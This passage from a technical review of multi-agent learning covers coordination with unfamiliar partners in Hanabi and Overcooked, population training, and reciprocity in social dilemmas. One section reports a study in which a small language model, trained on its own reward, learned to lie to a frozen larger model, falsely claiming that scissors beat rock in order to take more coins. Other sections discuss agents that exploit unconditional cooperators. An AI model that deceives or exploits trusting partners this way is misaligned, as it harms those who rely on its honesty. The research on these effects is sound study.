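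The first level of the method uses only grounded information, such as the fact that a card hinted as green is green. Developers can then train a second level with the level-1 policy as the new π₀, so that it treats earlier hints as coming from a sensible player. In Hanabi, level 1 scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so agents can get most of the points without any conventions. Level 4 scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, while Other-Play on the same network scored 24.14 and 21.77. With a bot that imitated human games, level 4 averaged 16.76 and Other-Play 8.55.

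The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. In the lever game they move simultaneously, which makes the method the same as self-play. Having one player move first in secret doesn't help, because the second player would assume that the first move was random. Each lever that pays 1 would then be worth 0.10, and the last lever 0.09. The second player would therefore choose among the nine levers that pay 1, and strangers would still match about one time in nine.

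### Ordinary self-play with more randomness

Forkel and colleagues obtained even better cross-play in Hanabi using ordinary self-play with a larger entropy bonus, a training term that favours more evenly spread action probabilities. They did not change the partner or the agent's beliefs. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. Raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous best of 24.30, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48.

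A game with three actions shows why this can work. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. If the partner chooses each action equally often, the first two actions each earn an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, and the third earns 1. The bonus keeps the partner's choices spread out long enough that the third action looks best. Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised learner reaches the same symmetrical policy from any starting point.

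That policy can still be poor. In the lever game, a partner that chooses evenly among the levers again makes the 0.9 lever look slightly worse than the others. In Yokai, only a bonus so large that the agents could hardly learn to play closed the gap between self-play and cross-play.

In Hanabi, changing one setting of the learning algorithm raised the cross-play score by 9 points, while adding Other-Play to SAD raised it by 12.8. This makes it harder to attribute an agent's behaviour to the co-players it trained with, so an experiment on exposure has to keep such settings fixed.

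### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Agents trained by one method may score well in cross-play with one another but still coordinate poorly with other partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*) built Hanabi bots from 101,096 two-player games played by people online, then improved them with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Paired with these bots, agents trained by off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, those trained by Other-Play 13.91, and those trained by ordinary self-play 10.16. The median for Other-Play was 19, so its low average probably reflects many games that ended in zero. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move directly, averaged 9.91 even when given a description of the players' conventions.

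Language models can settle on arbitrary conventions too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the cat-and-dog game. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would usually mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention. When given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the barrier. In a ten-round version, however, GPT-5.2 and another model given this instruction took the safe option every round and earned 50, compared with the 83 and 96 they earned without it by forming a convention as they played.

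Newer models do much better when they write and test a program instead of choosing each move. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written ones, and let it test the program only in self-play. These programs had the best cross-play scores in Yokai and in all six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where Other-Play had done badly. In Hanabi, the comparison included the human-like bots and a bot that follows H-group conventions, a published set of signals that many online players use.

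| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Human-like bots | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

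The large entropy bonus almost closed the cross-play gap but did not clearly improve results with either type of bot. The last method did best with both types. It trains a network in self-play and penalises it for departing from the moves of a program written with knowledge of the conventions. The network gains skill through self-play, while the penalty steers it towards signals that others already use.

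The models that wrote these programs had read a great deal of human text, which is a source of shared conventions. They recalled most of the H-group rules when Chirra and colleagues questioned them. Familiarity probably doesn't explain everything, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the Overcooked V2 layouts and its programs still beat every earlier method there. The stated goal also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. So testing against a copy need not produce private conventions if the agent is aiming for something other than success with that copy.

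Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) object in *ConventionPlay* to the aim of avoiding conventions. They argue that people often keep to conventions that grew out of their own history, even when a neutral solution exists, so an agent that knows only the neutral one will not fit in with them. They prefer to train an agent with many partners who follow different conventions, so that it learns to find out which ones a new partner can follow.

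## Training with a population of partners

Population play trains an agent with varied partners, which gives it a reason to learn that partners differ. An agent trained only with a copy of itself has no such reason. Nearly all research on population play concerns common-interest games, and much of that research uses Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, and both earn the same reward for each soup. In most kitchens either player can do any job, so the score depends on how they divide the work.

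### A set of partners, then a best response

The usual recipe has two stages. In the first, the developer builds a set of K partners, π₁ to π_K, and freezes their policies. In the second, a new agent, the cooperator, trains with partners drawn from the set. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the cooperator's objective as

(1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K)]

where J(π, π₁) is the expected return when the cooperator's policy π plays with partner 1. The cooperator is therefore a best response to the whole set.

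In the lever game, training with varied partners helps only if the cooperator has enough rounds to see what its partner chooses and can remember it. Suppose the set contains nine partners, each of which always chooses a different one of the nine levers that pay 1. In a single round the cooperator cannot know which partner it has, so it matches one time in nine, no more often than two agents trained separately by self-play. If each pair instead plays 20 rounds and sees each other's choices, a cooperator that copies its partner's previous choice earns at least 19. An agent trained only with a partner that chose lever 3 would keep choosing lever 3 and earn nothing with a partner that chose lever 7.

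In population-based training, a different method with a similar name, all members learn at the same time, often by playing with one another, and the algorithm periodically replaces weak members with altered copies of strong ones. Members that adapt to each other may drift towards a shared convention. In the two-stage recipe, the partners are frozen, so only the cooperator adapts. However, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses "population-based training" for the two-stage recipe.

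### Skill, randomness and disagreement

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in 2021, creates training partners through ordinary self-play. The developer runs self-play several times with different random seeds, saves each agent at several points during training, and uses every saved version as a partner. The different seeds are meant to produce different conventions, and the early versions serve as less skilled partners. A beginner may leave jobs half done, so the cooperator has to learn to finish them. Because the cooperator meets beginners and experts in random order, the method cannot show whether starting with beginners would help.

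Fictitious co-play does not force its training runs to differ. Teiletche and colleagues examined sets of four self-play agents in a game where two players must meet at any one of four landmarks. On average, a set covered only 2.8 of the landmarks, and in one set all four agents had settled on the same one. Saving earlier versions of each agent adds little variety, since they mostly have the same habits with less skill.

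Other methods reward the partners for being different. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Let π̄ be the average of all the partners' action probabilities in a given state. Each partner plays with its own copy and receives

R − α log π̄(a | s)

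where R is the ordinary reward and α is the weight of the bonus. An action therefore earns more if few partners in the set would take it. On average, before weighting, the bonus equals the entropy of π̄, which has two parts:

H(π̄) = average entropy of the individual partners + disagreement between them

The disagreement term, known as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if all the partners act alike. The table gives the values for two partners that can fetch either an onion or a dish.

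| Set of two partners | Individual entropy | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always fetch an onion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose at random | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One always fetches an onion, the other always a dish | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Two aimless partners earn the same bonus as two specialists, although only the specialists give the cooperator something to adapt to. In one Overcooked kitchen, raising α from 0 to 0.05 increased the entropy of the set from 0.99 to 1.79. The game has six actions, so the highest possible entropy is ln 6, or about 1.79, and the set as a whole was choosing almost evenly among them. Either specialised or erratic partners could produce that entropy. Zhao and colleagues saw more varied routines in their recordings, but also a cook that threw an onion into a random spot.

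Their second change is to how often the cooperator meets each partner. A cooperator that maximizes its average score can do well by perfecting its play with easy partners and neglecting the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners from 1 (highest return) to K (lowest) and draw each one with probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With four partners and β = 1, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The ranks are updated during training, so the partner drawn most often is the one that is currently most difficult.

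In the extreme case, the cooperator always trains with the partner it scores lowest with, and so maximizes its lowest score. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the set contains a partner whose policy is close enough to a new player's, this also limits how badly the cooperator can do with that player. Population play depends on having a partner in the set who resembles the new player.

When paired with a model of human play, cooperators trained with sets of five maximum-entropy agents outscored those from fictitious co-play in all five Overcooked kitchens tested, even though fictitious co-play had sets of ten. Both methods also used earlier saved versions of each agent. Removing either the entropy bonus or the priority given to difficult partners lowered the scores.

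Lupu, Cui and colleagues proposed trajectory diversity in 2021. It rewards disagreement over whole trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions in an episode, so two equally aimless partners would earn nothing. Estimating it involves ratios of probabilities over entire episodes, which can make training very noisy, and it did worse than the entropy bonus in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Teiletche and colleagues object that it also rewards unimportant differences, such as when two cooks take different routes round the kitchen but both only carry onions.

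CoMeDi, a method that Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced in 2023, trains partners to be incompatible with one another. Each new partner gains reward for playing well with a copy of itself and loses reward for playing well with the existing partner that suits it best. This alone would encourage sabotage, since a partner could detect that it was not playing with its copy and fail on purpose. CoMeDi therefore starts some games with an existing partner in one of the two roles, gives the new partner both roles at a random moment, and rewards what it achieves from there. A new partner that sabotaged the game before the switch would have to continue from the state it had damaged, making that reward harder to earn.

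### Roles written by a language model

PopGen, published in October 2026, defines variety by what the partners are trying to do. A language model describes ways to play, such as specialising in taking onions to the pot as a cook, and then writes a program for each. A model that can interpret images judges whether the resulting play fits the description, and another model suggests corrections if it does not. The cooperator then trains with these programs, prioritising the difficult ones.

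Teiletche and colleagues tested the cooperators in four games, each with four hand-scripted, held-out partners. PopGen used four training partners, while fictitious co-play used 12. PopGen's cooperators had the highest average score in all four games, although their lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game and in Overcooked was within the variation between runs. The table shows the average team reward in Overcooked.

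| Held-out partner | PopGen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Only fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

In the self-play runs that supplied partners for fictitious co-play, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of all the jobs done. The agents trained with these partners learned to handle the dishes, because the partners always took care of the onions. Fictitious co-play got its two zeros because neither agent cooked when the partner only served.

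PopGen averages 121 overall and CoMeDi 86, but PopGen leads only because of its score with the partner that loads and starts the pot. With the other three partners, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47. The test partners were all programs with fixed roles, not people. PopGen also trained with programs of this kind, while the other methods trained with neural networks, so the comparison may favour PopGen.

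Another Overcooked experiment gives clearer evidence that the kind of partner matters. Every cooperator trained with eight partners, but these had one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct behaviours among them. With only one or two behaviours, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst held-out partner was much higher, up to 39. The number of partners, the learning algorithm and the amount of training stayed the same, so the difference is due to which partners the agents met.

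### Partners that can change convention

The partners in all these sets lead and the cooperator follows. This works well when the partner cannot change, but it can lose reward when the partner can. Suppose two conventions give rewards of 1 and 0.5 per round, and the partner begins with the poorer one. Following it for 20 rounds yields 10. Insisting on the better convention for three rounds yields nothing in those rounds, then 17 over the rest if the partner switches, or 8.5 if it does not and the cooperator gives in. Insisting is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above about 18%. A cooperator trained only with fixed partners has never seen a partner switch, so it has learned not to insist.

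ConventionPlay, also from October 2026, adds partners that can switch conventions. Sriraman and colleagues first train fixed agents through self-play and group them into conventions by how well they score with one another. They then train adaptive agents, each of which learns to follow some of the conventions but never all. The final agent trains with both types, so it has to find out what its partner can do.

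The tests included a 20-round matching game, a landmark game, and Task-Relay, in which two players build an object by applying tools in sequence. The table gives normalised scores for versions in which every convention has a different value. The fourth column shows the best result from any earlier method, including fictitious co-play.

| Game | Held-out partners | Fictitious co-play | Best earlier method | ConventionPlay |
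|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Adaptive | 24.0 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 53.7 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 14.5 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The largest gain came in Task-Relay, where the older cooperators often deadlocked with adaptive partners because each waited for the other to commit. In the matching game with a partner fixed on the worst convention, most older methods adopted its convention after one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay kept testing for three to six. These extra rounds are wasted on a partner that can't switch. The loss was small in the table but larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value. There, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best earlier method scored 81.3.

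The adaptive test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, which could have made the test easier. But Sriraman and colleagues found the same pattern with hand-written adaptive partners.

### Varied kitchens in place of varied partners

These experiments suggest that training with varied partners produces agents that can adapt. Jha and colleagues found that varying the environment can provide much of the same benefit. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, uses plain self-play, so the agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the kitchen changes from one episode to the next. A generator places the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

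Jha and colleagues compared training in varied kitchens with fictitious co-play and with E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner partly random and trains the agent to predict its actions. Agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T learned in a single kitchen, and all agents trained for three billion steps. The agents trained in varied kitchens had the best average cross-play score in the five classic kitchens, even though they had not seen those kitchens before. On 100 further kitchens that no agent had seen, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero. Jha and colleagues think that an agent confined to one kitchen learns movements such as "go to the third cell from the left", while an agent that sees many kitchens has to learn what the task requires.

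Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play in two of the classic kitchens, 40 in each. Agents trained in varied kitchens scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did, even though the latter had trained in those two kitchens. They scored lower than E3T agents, but participants rated them the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and they collided with people least often. Participants also rated them the best at coordinating, which suggests that they weren't avoiding collisions just by keeping away from people. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person who plays inefficiently lowers the score.

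The comparison is between training in many kitchens with one partner and training in one kitchen with many partners. It does not show that partner variety is useless, and Jha and colleagues leave combining the two for later work. Self-play in many kitchens may also produce some partner variety, because the agent's copy behaves differently in each kitchen.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

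*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked to poor state coverage, meaning that the agent has met too few of the situations the game can produce. A new partner leaves onions and plates in places where the agent has never seen them, and the agent blunders for the same reason it would in a strange kitchen. Varied partners and varied kitchens both widen the range of situations the agent meets, which would explain why varied kitchens help. A better score in Overcooked therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything about partners.

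Gessler and colleagues designed a second version of the game in which familiarity with the situations is not enough. Players see different information, the game includes chance events, and some kitchens require the pair to agree on a signal as they play. The table averages the results Chirra and colleagues list for six of these kitchens. "Wider states" means self-play trained on a broader range of situations. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

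| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play, wider states | 164 | 12 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 program | 185 | 176 |

Fictitious co-play was the only older method whose average cross-play score was not negative in any kitchen, but its agents also scored poorly with their own copies. The language model had no set of partners to test its programs with. Coordinating with strangers therefore does not require varied partners during training, at least for a model trained on so much human text.

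### When agents come to model their partner

A variety of partners is not always sufficient either. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, so it gained by knowing what the partner was good at. Neither the reward nor the network was designed specifically to make it learn this.

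After training, Mon-Williams and colleagues tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal values as input. The probe did no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent watched its partner. The agents also used this information. When the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agents reassigned the jobs.

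Other agents trained with the same range of partners but could not choose the partner's job. The probe recovered much less from their memories than from those of agents that could choose, and less even than from those of agents trained with only one partner. Meeting different partners was not enough to make an agent represent the differences, because these agents could do little with the information. This matches the lever game, in which a cooperator gains from identifying its partner only if it can then act differently.

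*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with fixed weights could adapt to their partners by reading the record of play so far. It found no clear adaptation, even though the models had learned from about 150 million recorded steps of play with 80 partners generated by fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and similar methods. The test partners followed hand-written rules.

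In familiar kitchens, the three main methods averaged 8.1, 7.4 and 8.3 points, and a random agent averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the methods averaged 2.6, 6.9 and 3.4, and the random agent averaged 8.0. Scores did not generally rise over 100 episodes with the same partner. Much of the teams' score came from one type of partner that could make soup without help. Showing the models their partner's actions, giving them longer records or making them larger did not change the overall result.

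These models learned from recordings of other agents, whereas the recurrent agents learned by playing. The test partners were also deliberately unlike the training partners. The failure may therefore be due to the learning method or to how much the test partners differed from the training partners. It rules out the idea that every learner will adapt once it has seen enough partners.

### Rewards for good teamwork

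*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, May 2026) argues that no set of partners can cover everything people might do, and that the cooperator needs guidance on which kinds of teamwork are worth aiming for. The method first trains a set of teams with two bonuses. One resembles the maximum-entropy bonus. The other rewards an agent when its action makes a teammate more likely to soon take an action that changes the kitchen, as when one cook puts an onion within another's reach. Rewarding handovers directly had led agents to pass objects back and forth without cooking.

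A separate network then estimates how closely the current play resembles each team in the set. If p(m) is the estimated probability that it resembles team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the play is

Q = p(1)S(1) + p(2)S(2) + … + p(M)S(M)

The cooperator earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. For example, if play at first resembles only a team that scores 0.4, and soon after is equally likely to resemble that team or one that scores 1, then Q rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the bonus is 0.3 before weighting.

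The gains were largest in a kitchen where agents had to pass onions along a chain before they earned anything. There the method averaged 231.7 in teams of two, compared with 198.8 for maximum-entropy training. In a kitchen where rewards came easily, plain self-play scored higher, at 800.9 to the method's 775.7. Thirty people then played in a trial across three kitchens, some alone with an agent and some in pairs with an agent. The method significantly outscored both of its rivals in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. Sheng and Paleja changed the rewards as well as the partners, so their results show that partner variety can be improved on but do not isolate an effect of exposure.

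### Adapting to partners who want the same thing

The experiments with PopGen and ConventionPlay, which tested agents with co-players they had never met, support the first of the five claims, that the kind of co-player matters. The agents learned to work out what a partner was doing and respond in the way that earned them the most reward. In a common-interest game, that response also earns the most for the partner. A cook who fetches onions for someone who only serves is not being generous, since both receive the same reward for the soup.

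The same ability would have different effects if the players' interests conflicted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that could recognise its co-player would earn the most by cooperating with tit-for-tat and defecting against an unconditional cooperator. ConventionPlay tests whether a partner will switch conventions, which benefits both players only because they value the conventions equally. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player that did this could hold out for its favourite concert until the other gave in. Population play makes an agent better at adapting to others, but the rewards determine whether it uses that skill to help or exploit them.

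## Which co-players teach reciprocity and which teach exploitation

In a social dilemma, whether cooperation or exploitation earns an agent more depends largely on how its co-player responds to defection. A developer can therefore make either one the better policy by choosing the co-players.

### How the mix of co-players changes the incentive

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each co-player it meets. A share p of the co-players always cooperate, a share q always defect, and a share r play tit-for-tat. With the scores given earlier for each pairing, a learner that always defects averages 500p + 100q + 104r, and one that plays tit-for-tat averages 300p + 99q + 300r. Always defecting earns more when

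200p + q > 196r

By playing tit-for-tat instead of always defecting, a learner gives up 200 times as much payoff against an unconditional cooperator as against an unconditional defector. If the other co-players always defect, tit-for-tat earns the learner more than always defecting even when only 1% of co-players play tit-for-tat. If the others always cooperate, about 51% must play it.

Adding defectors to the co-players can favour cooperation. When 60% of co-players always cooperate and 40% play tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 342 points on average and tit-for-tat earns 300. If defectors replace half of the unconditional cooperators, always defecting earns 222 and tit-for-tat earns 240.

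The condition also depends on the number of rounds, n, and becomes 2np + q > (2n − 4)r. In a two-round game the right side is zero, so tit-for-tat cannot be the better policy, however many co-players use it.

### Learners that can tell co-players apart

A learner with memory can do better than either policy by testing each co-player. Suppose it defects in the first round. If the co-player defected too, the learner defects for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates in the second round and sees how the co-player responded to the defection. If the co-player cooperated anyway, the learner defects from then on. If the co-player retaliated, the learner keeps cooperating unless the retaliation continues.

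| Co-player | Learner plays tit-for-tat | Learner tests, then adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 498 |
| Always defects | 99 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 299 |
| Grim trigger | 300 | 102 |

The test loses 1 point against tit-for-tat and gains 198 against an unconditional cooperator, so it raises the learner's average score even if there is only one unconditional cooperator for every hundred tit-for-tat players. Adding reciprocators therefore doesn't protect the unconditional cooperators. The learner has a reason to cooperate with the reciprocators, but it still earns more by exploiting anyone who never retaliates.

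An agent that defects to test a grim-trigger player loses a lot, because a single defection ends cooperation for good. If the mix includes grim-trigger players, testing is worthwhile only when unconditional cooperators are about as common as grim-trigger players. But grim trigger did very badly in Coins, where it treated harmless moves as defections. Forgiving co-players cope better with accidents, but an agent also loses less by testing them.

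### Fixed teachers

Lerer and Peysakhovich examined what agents learn from different co-players in Coins. A teacher with a fixed policy played against a new agent that learned to maximize its own score. Learners paired with a purely cooperative teacher came to exploit it by taking coins of both colours. Those paired with a purely defecting teacher also learned to grab every coin, though more slowly. Those paired with the switching agent, which punishes a co-player that has gained too much by defecting, learned to cooperate.

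The game, the reward and the learning algorithm were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the kind of co-player. The teacher also earned more by reciprocating than by being greedy. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, but punishment works only if agents give enough weight to distant rewards, and training was unstable when they did.

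A reciprocating teacher rewards cooperation but not reciprocity. Against tit-for-tat, a learner earns 300 whether it always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat itself, so nothing pushes it to retaliate against defectors. In the mixture above, tit-for-tat earns 99q more than always cooperating, entirely because it does better against the defectors. Teaching reciprocity therefore takes at least two kinds of co-player, reciprocators to make cooperation worthwhile and defectors to make retaliation worthwhile. The Coins experiment measured how learners behaved with their own teachers, so it does not show whether the cooperative learners would have resisted a defector.

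*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher can be effective while it is still learning. The agent never sees its co-player's reward. It predicts the co-player's response to each of its actions, then estimates the co-player's return by calculating what it would earn if the two swapped places. It adds this estimate to its own expected return for a cooperative policy and subtracts it for a defecting one. The agent cooperates until the co-player's actions have reduced its return by more than a set amount, defects for a fixed number of steps, and then cooperates again.

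The co-player used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two PPO learners ended in mutual defection, earning a combined 2 per round. A PPO learner exploited an agent that used only the cooperative policy, earning 3.7 while the agent earned 0.7. When a PPO learner played the switching agent, their combined payoff rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the switching agent was frozen or learning at the same time.

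The Traveler's Dilemma gave a weaker result. Each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The highest possible combined payoff is 20. Two PPO learners averaged 14, a PPO learner paired with a frozen switching agent averaged 19.3, and a PPO learner paired with a switching agent that was still learning averaged 16.8.

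In both studies, the designers programmed the teacher's switching rule. The experiments show that a reciprocating co-player can make a self-interested learner cooperate, but they don't show how the first reciprocator would arise.

### Language models trained on their own reward

Before a language model plays any games, it has learned from many descriptions of trust and fairness, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025) tested whether this background prevents greed when models learn by playing against themselves. They used three games of ten rounds each.

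The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The actions were called A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise the game. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the items are split in proportion to the claims. The players' combined payoff is highest when each claims only the items it values more than the other does.

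Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Each player is privately dealt a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, claim coins, and then see each other's hands. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins a round and earns an average of 27.5 per round. If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each earns an average of 50 per round.

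Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a standard algorithm that rewarded each player for its own score. Models from every family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models initially scored above the payoff for mutual defection but fell to it during training. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

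Training against a trusting co-player produced deception as well. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. When it held scissors and the other player held rock, it might claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. The result held on average over three training runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern after about 150 steps.

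Both deceived models were from 2025 and did little reasoning before answering, so current models may be harder to fool this way. The experiment still illustrates the problem with unconditional cooperators. The frozen model did not learn from its losses, so training did not discourage the small model from lying.

### Shaping a co-player that learns

A co-player that learns can change its policy in response to how others treat it, and an agent can use this to influence what the co-player learns. This is called opponent shaping. The stubborn concert-goer in Bach or Stravinsky used it to exploit a friend, but it can also lead to cooperation. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first learning rule for agents that shape their opponents.

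Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings of the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other player's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

The gradient is the direction in which the other player would change its policy to earn more, and η is the size of its step. Because that direction depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner can choose a policy that makes the other player's next step a move toward cooperation.

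In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.98 a round, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners' play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. In Coins, about 80% of the coins they took were of their own colour. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA learner gained more.

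LOLA is impractical for large models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a simpler rule, and proved that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. The rule uses the advantage, which is how much better an action turns out than the average expected in that situation. Ordinary training makes the action in round t more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

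A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where A₂ is the co-player's advantage, β sets the strength of the new term and γ is the discount factor. The sum in brackets records how well the player has done in earlier rounds. If it is positive, training favours actions that help the co-player. If it is negative, training favours actions that hurt the co-player.

For example, take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the player and 3 for its co-player, so ordinary training discourages it. If the player's advantage in the previous round was 2, with nothing before that, the formula gives −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, and training encourages the action. If the player's previous advantage was −2 instead, the result is −3.43, and training discourages the action more strongly than ordinary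 training would.

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this rule, using eight random seeds for each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with their own copies and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against defectors after losing the first round. The table gives average scores in the other two games, listed in the order the players are named where the players differ. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

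| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator with greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The new agents lost little to greedy agents and did much better with copies of themselves, as reciprocators should. But they also took more than their share from cooperators, partly because two of the eight seeds failed and ended in greedy play. If those two scored exactly what greedy agents do, the other six averaged about 43 with cooperators in Trust-and-Split and left them about 44, which is not exploitation. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 for the six agents and 114 for the cooperators, so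 even the successful agents exploited cooperators there.

Piche and colleagues also froze the new agents and trained a self-interested agent against them. The self-interested agent learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of agent had learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B. A language model trained this way can therefore replace the hand-built teacher in Coins. Instructions alone were not enough, since an untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other games.

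### What a buffer of past selves adds

The method also changed the co-players, so that the agent played its current copy in half of the games and an earlier version of itself, drawn from a stored set (a buffer), in the other half. To find out which part of the method mattered, Piche and colleagues removed one part at a time and trained three seeds of each version. The table gives the average score when agents play their own copies.

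| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
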